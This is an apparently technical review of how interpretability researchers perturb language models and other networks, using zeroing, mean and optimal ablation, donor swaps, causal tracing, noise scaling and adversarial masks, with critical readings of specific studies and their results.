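Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zeroing without claiming that zero is neutral. They studied attention heads that became active in models' circuits after training for step-by-step reasoning, and wanted to know how turning off a group of heads completely affects benchmark scores. Mean replacement doesn't answer that question, because it leaves the heads' average contribution in place. It also requires a suitable reference set, but their mathematical problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning.

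In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6, a drop of about one problem in thirty. Zeroing heads found on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. This caution is necessary because a score of zero on every benchmark could mean either that the heads supply something essential or that the model can no longer produce coherent text.

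Another of their reasons is less convincing. In a pilot on AMC, an easier competition, accuracy fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they mean-replaced five reasoning heads or five heads from the original model's circuit. Park and colleagues attribute the similar drops to the reference set, but the parts of the two groups' outputs that vary between problems may matter about equally. Separating groups that the researcher expected to differ doesn't make a method more accurate. In the main experiment, zeroing the original model's heads lowered AMC accuracy from 66.2 to 53.0, while zeroing the reasoning heads lowered it to 59.0.

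### What the comparisons found

Li and Janson compared replacements on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Their reference replacement was each component's output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps nearly everything except the information the task needs, so it should cause little disruption. The table first gives the correlation between each method's ranking of components and the reference ranking. It then gives, for the median component, the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each method.

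| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched donor | Optimal damage as share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random donor | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched donor | 1 | 88.9% |

Zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, and mean replacement did three times as much. Li and Janson conclude that earlier methods mostly measured misleading signals. That conclusion holds for information about the particular input. But an optimal constant, like the mean, can preserve what a component contributes to every sentence in the task. Zeroing removes that contribution, so some of its extra damage may come from losing something the model needs.

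Li and Janson also tested circuits with 1,000 connections. With optimal constants outside the circuit, the gap between the circuit's predictions and the full model's was 62% smaller than for circuits built with mean replacement and 88% smaller than for those built with random donors. Circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand came much closer to the best possible for their size when the replacements were optimal. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since the hand-built circuits rest on detailed study. However, trained constants may also make up for what an incorrect circuit leaves out, which weakens this evidence.

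Pochinkov and colleagues instead masked randomly chosen attention neurons, 10% more at a time, in two text-generating models (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a model that fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT). With half the neurons masked, the models' top prediction was correct in these percentages of cases:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
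| None masked | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling (best variant) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Zero, the mean and the most common value give similar results, probably because most of these neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, which makes the three values nearly equal. The experiment used only three random selections of neurons, and the two-point advantage of the most common value over the mean in OPT is about as large as the variation between selections. With 90% masked, zero was the best constant for RoBERTa, at 11.2% against 6.4% for the most common value. The low scores for resampling are little evidence against Chan and colleagues' method, because the donors here were random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random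 pixels, whereas Chan and colleagues draw theirs from the task's own data.

Tests from 2026 confirm that the choice of replacement affects results, but they don't show that the optimal constant is the right choice. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* checks whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Optimal constants improved the match for some circuits that complete Python documentation, but large gaps remained on the sentences about Mary and John. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found with matched donors on the documentation task scored 0.92 under mean replacement in one Llama model but 0.00 in a larger one. The replacement can also change how search methods rank. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods did well with swapped activations but much worse with zeroing.

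Repeating an experiment with a second replacement value is a useful check only if the result could have been different. Guo, Du and Chen repeated their comparison of swapping and zeroing in GPT-2 small, using mean replacement instead of zeroing. The first MLP layer again had the largest effect on factual recall, which is informative. Swapping also still had a larger effect than mean replacement in both blocks they focused on, but that had to happen if the network were roughly linear, because a swap then has twice the squared effect of mean replacement.

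### Average output and variation in a single head

When an experimenter zeroes a sparse autoencoder feature, the first-order split that Guo, Li and Chen use takes a simple form. If z is the feature's activation and s is the slope of Y along the feature's direction, the average effect is

−E[zs] = −E[z]·E[s] − cov(z, s)

with the terms summed over token positions. The covariance is large when a feature is active mainly on the inputs where Y is sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the slope is 0.5 on that 1% and 0 elsewhere. Zeroing changes Y by −0.05 on average. The mean term accounts for −0.0005 of this and the covariance term for −0.0495.

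The covariance term was larger for 17–52% of the features they examined, depending on the model. That share also depended heavily on how they selected features. In the two Gemma models, it was 34% and 39% for their main selection, but 3–4% when they took the features with the strongest linear association with the answer from among those active at the last token on at least a tenth of prompts.

They mainly tested whether the scores researchers use to discover features predict the effects of intervening on those features. They fitted a linear probe to each feature's activation at the last token and used it to predict the effect of adding a small amount of the feature. The median true effect was 2.8–4.6% of the prediction. When zeroing a feature had any effect, the probe predicted the correct sign in 17–35% of cases. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an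 appreciable effect when zeroed, although the probe predicted almost none. In nearly all of these cases, the probe missed the effect because the feature was never active at the last token.

The same split explains why zeroing a component and replacing it with its mean can give different results. Mean replacement leaves only the covariance term, so to first order the average effects of the two interventions differ by the mean term.

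In an extreme example from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the choice of replacement value reversed the direction of the measured effect. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, found a feature that responds to repeated words, and masked the layer's attention heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences ending in a repeated token. Zeroing head L12H3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%.

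Both can be true. If the first-order formula held, the head's average output would account for a drop of 64 percentage points, and its variation between sequences would offset 7 of them. That would mean the head steadily supports the feature, but the variation in its output doesn't. The true division may differ because this autoencoder keeps only the 100 most active features at each token. A feature that loses steady support can drop out of that group even if the missing support carried no information about repetition.

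The mean replacement result doesn't prove that the head doesn't respond to repetition, either. The average came from the same 2,000 sequences, which all contained a repeated token, so it may include some of what the head writes in response to repetition. An average over similar sequences without repetition would be a better test. The result comes from one layer of one model, so it doesn't establish how often such reversals occur. For another feature in the same autoencoder, masking head L12H6 produced a drop of about 30% with either replacement.

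### Matching the value to the question

Zeroing is suitable for testing whether the model can work without any of a component's output. If accuracy also drops sharply on unrelated tasks, the experimenter should suspect that zeroing disrupted the model more generally before concluding that the component holds some particular knowledge or skill.

Replacing a component with its mean over inputs that resemble the test inputs but lack a particular piece of information tests whether the component carries that information. For a single neuron, the most common value can be used instead if the neuron has one clear resting value and is rarely near its mean. Optimal ablation is the best choice for estimating how much worse the model performs without the component's information about the input. It takes a lot of computation, which is easier to justify for a few components or one finished circuit than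 for a first search. A claim that a component's information is irrelevant should also hold when the component's value is resampled from other inputs.

If different replacements give the same result, the choice matters little. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) both repeated skill experiments with zero, mean and matched-donor replacement to check this. If the results differ, the claim should name the part of the output that matters. For L12H3, the evidence supports the claim that the feature depends on the head's average output, but not that the head signals to the feature that a word has been repeated.

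## Choosing the kind and size of random perturbation

Anyone who adds noise to a network has to decide where to add it, how large to make it and which directions to perturb. Each decision can change which components appear to matter.

Noise on the embeddings of a few input tokens hides those tokens from every layer, so it tests how much the answer depends on them. It doesn't by itself show which components matter, because all of them work from damaged input. Noise on one component's activation leaves everything before that component intact and tests how sensitive the rest of the network is to its output. Noise on a component's weights changes how it turns inputs into outputs. A single draw of weight noise causes related errors on every input, so an experimenter needs several draws to rule out an unlucky one.

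*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* uses weight noise to simulate a theory of speech production in which damage weakens all connections at once. It rejects dropout because zeroing random activations has abrupt effects that don't increase steadily with the amount of dropout.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing adds noise to embeddings and then restores clean values. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle".

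1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the other tokens alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The subject keeps its noise, but the experimenter resets the stream at one token and one layer to its saved value. Later layers then compute from that value as usual.

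Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where clean values bring the answer back. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses the result as a percentage of the lost probability:

share recovered = 100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that the model could complete correctly and drew noise ten times for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring the stream late in the network at the last token of the prompt also raised it, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that position.

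The stream after layer 15 contains the outputs of all the layers up to that point, so this result doesn't identify a component. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention blocks recovered 1.6.

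Meng and colleagues then restored the stream at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers still did. This is better evidence than the map alone that the answer depends on the MLP layers in between. They concluded that these layers recall facts about the subject, but this doesn't establish whether the layers are the right place to edit a fact.

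Results vary somewhat between prompts. For a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, restoring "Mitsubishi" mattered but restoring "Electric" did not. The overall pattern also appears in models other than GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues found it in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found it in four models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

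### Noise compared with swapped words

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing but swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 when noise had corrupted the subject, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

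Restoring several layers together also raised the peak. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may together complete a computation that none completes alone, or a wide window may keep corrupted information from re-entering. In either case, the peak should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

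Noise and swaps may give different results because they remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European buildings, so swapping one for the other preserves whatever the model infers from that, while noise removes it. A layer that only identifies the subject as a landmark would therefore show an effect under noise but not under a swap, much as zeroing reveals a constant contribution that resampling leaves in place.

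Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also breaks the mechanisms under study. Their evidence comes from running GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They corrupted only the second "Mary", either with noise or by replacing it with "John". The replacement makes "Mary" the right answer.

The name mover heads copy the answer into the output. On intact sentences, they gave the correct name 58% of their attention. After noise was added, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other name. This split is weak evidence that the mechanism is broken, because a working mechanism would also divide its attention if it had lost the information about which name occurs twice.

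In a more convincing experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine which name the name movers attend to. They measured the logit margin on a scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). It recovered to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had evidently also disturbed the name movers by some other route.

The two kinds of corruption also identified different heads. With the probability of the correct name as the measure, swaps detected one of the three name movers but neither of the two heads that respond to a repeated name. Noise detected one of those two heads and none of the name movers. It also made another head that responds to the repetition appear to harm the answer, although earlier work had found that this head helps.

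Some of these differences come from the measure. Swaps reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so a head that works against that answer had almost no room to lower it further. Noise left the probability at 0.13, which may be why noise detected both of the heads known to oppose the correct name, while swaps detected only one. Swaps detected both when the measure was the logit margin instead of probability.

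Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps, with noise only where no suitable replacement exists. They don't dismiss the noise results as illusions. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps even produced a more concentrated MLP effect than noise did.

### How large the noise should be

Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If an embedding's coordinates average about zero and have standard deviation σ, the noisy embedding has an expected squared size of 10σ² per coordinate. The noise contributes 9σ² of that, so little of the subject remains. With noise of standard deviation σ, the subject still contributes half of the squared size, and they found that the answer's probability fell too little for tracing.

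No single σ suits every layer of a network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measured how much noise probes can tolerate at different layers of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The model's root-mean-square activation grows from about 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is 77% as large as the signal in early layers and 10% as large in late ones. Scaling the noise to each layer's activations removed most of the apparent difference in robustness between layers. This is less of a problem when comparing components in the same layer, but their outputs can still differ greatly in size.

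An experimenter can scale noise to an activation's length or to its natural variation between inputs. The two methods can give very different amounts of noise. In the earlier example, component a₁ is always 2, so noise of 10% of its length has a standard deviation of 0.2, while noise matched to its variation is zero. Scaling to length is better for testing how precise a signal has to be, while scaling to variation is better for testing how much the activation's natural variation matters.

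### Which directions the noise should take

The usual Gaussian noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction, whereas activations vary more in some directions than in others. If a layer's activations vary in only 50 of 1,000 dimensions, then on average just 5% of the noise, measured by squared length, falls in those 50.

Noise can instead have a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. For small noise, the mean squared effect on Y is then approximately

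gᵀΣg

where g is again the gradient of Y. Isotropic noise gives σ²‖g‖², as before. If Σ is the component's own covariance, the formula gives V, the variance of the component's contribution to Y. To first order, that is also the mean squared effect of mean replacement. Matching the noise to the data therefore turns a test of sensitivity into something close to a test of how much the component's variation matters.

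A fair comparison between shapes of noise has to hold the amount of noise constant, because otherwise one shape could seem more harmful only because it contains more noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) holds it constant by rescaling each covariance matrix until the average variance per dimension is the same.

The distribution used to draw random directions can change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found that GPT-2 small was much less sensitive to isotropic random directions than to random directions matched to the mean and covariance of real activations. An isotropic baseline can therefore make the model seem unusually sensitive to almost any other direction.

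The choice of baseline has already changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders. An earlier experiment, described in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), replaced an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. This changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, so the autoencoder's errors seemed unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a better baseline, and the errors no longer seemed unusual. Heimersheim also became less confident in his earlier result that directions towards other real activations are especially sensitive.

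### How far activations can move before the output changes

Noise can be so small that no component seems to matter. To measure how far an activation can move, researchers often rotate it without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

where d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to a. Keeping the length constant separates the effect of changing direction from the effect of making the activation larger. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output barely changed until θ reached about 40°, by which point the activation had moved about two-thirds of its own length. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution had no such plateau, so the output began to change at once.

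Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. They infer that similar prompts share a stable region and that dissimilar prompts lie in different ones.

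In two families of models with up to 7 billion parameters, the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, and untrained models had none. The Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern. Crossing a single boundary between regions could also switch the sign of hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a large change inside the network does not necessarily cause a large change in the output.

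Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Small noise may therefore have less effect in an early layer than in a late one, even if it is scaled correctly, because more MLP layers come after it and can suppress it.

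The width of a plateau also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They compared directions for single concepts, such as the average difference between matched sentences about "he" and "she", with mixtures of two such directions. If s₁ and s₂ are the distances needed along each direction alone, and x and y are the parts of a mixed push along each, they describe the edge of the plateau by

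(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1

When p is 2 and the two distances are equal, a mixture has to go as far as a single direction. When p is higher, the mixture has to go further. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones, and concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. With equal distances, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction, which is only about 5% further when p is 2.30.

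Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think that networks may correct small errors while letting real concepts through. They acknowledge that the plateaus could have other causes. For example, networks might return stray activations to the region that real ones occupy. On one measure, sensitivity varied up to about 70-fold between directions, so an average over a few random draws could miss the most sensitive directions. It is safer to test a range of noise sizes over many draws and report both the size at which the output starts to change and the spread between draws.

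### Random masks and worst-case masks

Random perturbation can also shrink a component by a random amount. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use this to divide a network's weights into parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. On a given input it has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which specifies how far the experimenter can shrink it without changing the network's output. During training, a random number r between 0 and 1 determines the mask that multiplies the subcomponent:

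m = g + (1 − g)r

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The training penalises differences between the masked and original networks' outputs and also pushes every g towards 0. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if shrinking it changes the output. Measuring g directly for every subcomponent and input would be impractical, so small auxiliary networks learn to predict it.

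In the three-component example, a₁ and a₂ would have importance 1 on every test input, and a₃ would have importance 0. Causal importance thus separates the components an output needs from those it doesn't, but it doesn't rank the needed components by the size of their effects.

The masks vary independently because removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together is too weak a test. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Independent random masks sometimes remove one part without the other, so the test can detect that each part matters.

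Random masks can still miss rare, damaging combinations. Suppose that 1,000 supposedly unimportant parts each contribute 0.01 to the output, half of them positively and half negatively. With independent masks between 0 and 1, most of the changes cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of only 0.09. Removing only the 500 positive parts changes the output by 5, but random draws will almost never come close to this combination.

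Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore add adversarial masks in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They start with masks in the permitted range and follow the gradient towards those that do the most damage. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to withstand these masks as well as random ones.

Their main argument for this stricter test is that it can detect a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition would contain a separate part for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone. Removing all the other parts together would leave every answer correct, even though the parts had nothing to do with how the network computes. Leaving some of the other parts in place would interfere with the answer. In a genuine decomposition, parts that explain one input can stay in place while the network processes another,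 so explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the whole network.

When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found 9,972 active subcomponents, of which the model needed about 205 at an average token position. Random masks raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. With 20 steps of adversarial search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83, but with 320 steps it reached 40.2. Most random combinations of low-importance subcomponents can therefore be masked with little effect, but some combinations cannot.

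Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but doubt that complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine tiny stray effects from parts that play no real role in a computation. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to perform. That is sensible for editing a model, but it makes a part's importance depend partly on what researchers intend to do with it.

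### Measuring what a layer can transmit

Effective information is a measure of how much one layer can transmit to the next, whatever inputs the network normally receives. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, set every unit in a layer to an independent random value, with all values in its range equally likely. This is maximum-entropy noise, the least predictable kind. They then measured the mutual information between the two layers, which is the number of bits that the second layer's values reveal about the first's:

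EI = I(L₁; L₂), given do(L₁ = maximum-entropy noise)

For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72. A much larger weight pushes the unit's output close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, so the output carries little information about the input.

Mattsson and colleagues express effective information as sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection transmits when only its input unit receives noise. Degeneracy is the information lost because connections overlap. For example, if two units feed a third, different pairs of input values can produce the same output, so both values can't be recovered from it.

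Because the measure ignores the data, it is better suited to studying how a network might respond to inputs it has never seen than to finding out what a component does on a particular task. It would give credit to a₃, even though a₃ is inactive on all the test inputs. Giving every unit an independent value also creates combinations that real inputs never produce.

This method also takes too much computation to use on large layers. Mattsson and colleagues used 10 million noise samples for networks with at most 25 units per layer. If an experimenter sorts each unit's values into eight bins, six units have 262,144 possible joint states, and a layer of 768 units has 8⁷⁶⁸.

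### Models that recognise the noise

Language models can often detect noise added to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences each. At one of the sentences, they applied either Gaussian noise or dropout to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. With a strong enough perturbation, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right.

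Each model had a range of noise sizes that it could detect while still answering at least 95% of easy questions about the sentences correctly, so the models were not simply choosing the perturbed sentence whatever the question. This range was 0.003 to 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 to 0.22 for Qwen3-32B, which is another reason not to compare models using the same raw amount of noise. For most models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the model detected noise only because it made a sentence seem less likely.

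When shown a single sentence and asked whether it had a perturbation, no model said yes to more than 12.6% of unperturbed sentences. With the strongest noise in the range, most models said yes at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo 3.1 32B could already locate the noise to some extent after pre-training, before it had learned to follow instructions. Two Qwen models could partly distinguish noise from dropout without examples.

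Noise can add a signal to a component as well as damage one, so a change in the output may be partly a response to the noise itself. Noise can also have an effect when the answer to an easy question stays the same, since the same model may be able to identify the sentence that received the noise.

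## Studies that measure the same components both ways

Guo, Du and Chen ranked the 24 attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small's 12 layers for factual recall, using two interventions on the same prompts. The first MLP layer ranked 1st by donor swapping and 9th by zeroing. The donor swap was the random change in their study, and they added no noise. The donor was not completely random, because they drew it from the ten prompts most similar in logit margin and in each layer's estimated direct effect on the answer.

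Both interventions apply only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. One prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which GPT-2 small completes with "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output for the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

On 500 pairs of factual prompts, the layer's Sobol-style index was 2.31 times as high for swapping as for zeroing. The difference was 0.103, which implies indices of about 0.18 for the swap and 0.08 for zeroing. Estimated direct effects ranked the layer 11th, and a refined form of attribution patching ranked it 13th. The swap ranking was stable across three runs with different random seeds, with the first MLP layer scoring three to four times as high as the runner-up in each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the first attention block ranked highest,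 so the top component is early in both models but is a different type of block.

Guo, Du and Chen read the positive difference as a sign that the layer carries content. On the sentences about Mary and John the difference is negative, so the same layer looks like what they call a substrate, a component that the computation depends on regardless of the content it carries. The attention blocks in layers 9 and 10 appear to be the main carriers of content for those sentences. Guo, Du and Chen therefore treat a component's role as depending on the task and the choice of donors as well as on the component itself.

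The reversal may have a simpler explanation. Only one attention block comes before the first MLP layer, so the layer's input at the last token mostly reflects the last word. Factual prompts end in different words, such as "by" and "in". A swap can therefore combine the embedding of "by" with the MLP output for "in", whereas zeroing removes the MLP output without adding a conflicting one. The sentences about Mary and John all end in "to", so a swap there changes very little. If this explanation is right, the layer does carry content, but perhaps little more than the identity of the last word. Donor prompts that end in the same word but concern a different relation would test this.

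### Separating the subject from the relation

A factual prompt combines a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, with a relation, such as who owns it. Guo, Du and Chen tested which of the two a block carries, using 47 subjects that each appear in at least three relations. They compared donors that share the original prompt's subject or relation with donors that share neither. If a block carries the relation, a donor with the same relation should do less damage. The table gives the swap index for 141 pairs of each kind.

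| Donor | First MLP layer | Layer 9 attention |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | little change |

The first MLP layer mainly carries the relation, and the attention block in layer 9 mainly carries the subject. When Guo, Du and Chen split the last three layers into individual heads, head 8 of layer 9 ranked first. Earlier work had identified it as a head that retrieves facts.

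Their theory treats a block's output as the sum of a subject part, a relation part and a remainder. Let P, R and E be the variances that these three parts contribute to Y. If Y responds almost linearly to the swap, then

S(same subject) = (R + E)/Var(Y) and S(same relation) = (P + E)/Var(Y)

Subtracting one index from the other cancels the remainder, so the sign of the difference shows whether the relation or the subject contributes more. If the same model also holds for donors that differ in both relation and subject, their index is (P + R + E)/Var(Y), and the three measurements determine all three parts. Under that assumption, for the first MLP layer, the relation accounts for about 62% of the swap's effect, the subject for 20% and the remainder for 18%.

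Donors with the same subject were less closely matched to the original prompts than donors with the same relation. Their logit margins typically differed from those of the original prompts by 1.63 times as much. Guo, Du and Chen argue that this makes their result for the first MLP layer conservative, but the opposite seems more likely, because poorer matches should cause larger effects, which would inflate the 0.172 and exaggerate the importance of the relation. The layer 9 result, by contrast, holds despite the poorer matches. They do report that the pattern in both blocks remains after they correct for differences between the groups of donors.

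Prompts with the same relation also tend to have similar wording, and Guo, Du and Chen describe the layer as sensitive to the relation or template. Their design separates the subject from the rest of the prompt better than it separates a relation's meaning from its wording.

### Following the change through later layers

A change in the first MLP layer could reach the output simply by remaining in the residual stream. To test this, Guo, Du and Chen swapped the layer's output and then clamped later blocks, meaning that they held those blocks' outputs at their original values. They measured

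share recovered = 1 − (mean squared change with clamping) / (mean squared change without it)

Clamping both the late attention blocks and the late MLP blocks recovered 0.82 of the effect (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86). The late MLP blocks accounted for 0.57 on their own and the late attention blocks for 0.17, while 0.08 was common to both. Most of the swap's effect therefore depends on how the late layers respond to it.

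This doesn't establish that late layers respond specifically to the relation. Their original outputs contain much of the evidence for the original answer, so restoring those outputs would probably repair many kinds of early damage. A useful comparison would be to clamp the same blocks after zeroing the first MLP layer or swapping some other early block.

When Guo, Du and Chen used mean replacement instead of zeroing, the difference from the swap fell from 0.103 to 0.067, so mean replacement must have done 0.036 more damage on the index than zeroing. This could not happen if slopes were constant and curvature negligible. The last-word explanation can account for it, because an average over prompts blends the layer's outputs for many different last words, and the blend may conflict with the embedding of the actual last word.

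In a more practical test, they kept only two of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 small and zeroed the other 22. With the top two by the swap ranking, the first MLP layer and the attention block in layer 9, the model answered 70.0% of the factual prompts correctly and retained 78.5% of its original logit margin. With the top two by the zeroing ranking, it answered 57.4% correctly and retained 26.4% of the margin. The swap ranking thus did better even at predicting the result of zeroing many blocks together. This is good evidence that zeroing blocks one at a time had undervalued the first MLP layer, although it comes from a single pair of blocks per ranking in one small model.

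### Masking and noise in image classifiers

Researchers compared masking with noise well before most of this work was on language models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied how networks that memorise their training data differ from those that learn general patterns. They trained image classifiers on data with some of the labels shuffled. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it.

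They then zeroed more and more units in random order and recorded how fast training accuracy fell. In a separate test, they added Gaussian noise to every unit at once, scaled to each unit's variance. Networks trained on shuffled labels were more fragile under both interventions, in a simple network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for small photographs. The result for zeroing also held in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

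Morcos and colleagues added noise because zeroing one unit at a time tests only directions that line up with single units. Adding noise to all the units shifts their activations in random combinations of those directions. Both methods identified the same networks as fragile, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would identify the same units, because adding noise to every unit at once can't rank individual units.

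In the photograph classifiers, Morcos and colleagues also found that fixing units at their mean activation did significantly more damage than zeroing them. Li and Janson found the reverse for the typical component of GPT-2 small. The activation function may explain the difference. The image classifiers use ReLU, so their units are often at zero and may rarely be near their mean. If so, replacing a unit's activation with its mean sends an unusual signal on every image, and these signals add up when many units are masked together.

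### Models compared with aphasia patients

In 2026, several groups looked for an outside standard for judging damage to a language model. They chose aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, because clinicians have recorded patients' errors in detail.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a standard clinical test, in which patients name 175 pictures, to LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. In each run they damaged one of the model's 40 layers by selecting between 10% and 100% of the coordinates of the residual stream and altering every weight in that layer connected to them. They counted correct answers, failures to respond and five kinds of error. They considered a damaged model to match a patient if at least six of these seven counts fell within the variation expected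 when a patient takes the test twice.

Before the main study, the researchers compared three kinds of damage on 81 patients. The last row is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the number of patients matched. It measures how much the result depended on which units they happened to select.

| | Noise | "Ablation" | "Zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selections of units | 10 | 6 | 9 |
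| Patients matched in six or seven categories | 80.7% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Patients matched in all seven | 36.5% | 26.5% | 6.7% |
| Variation between selections | 5.3% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

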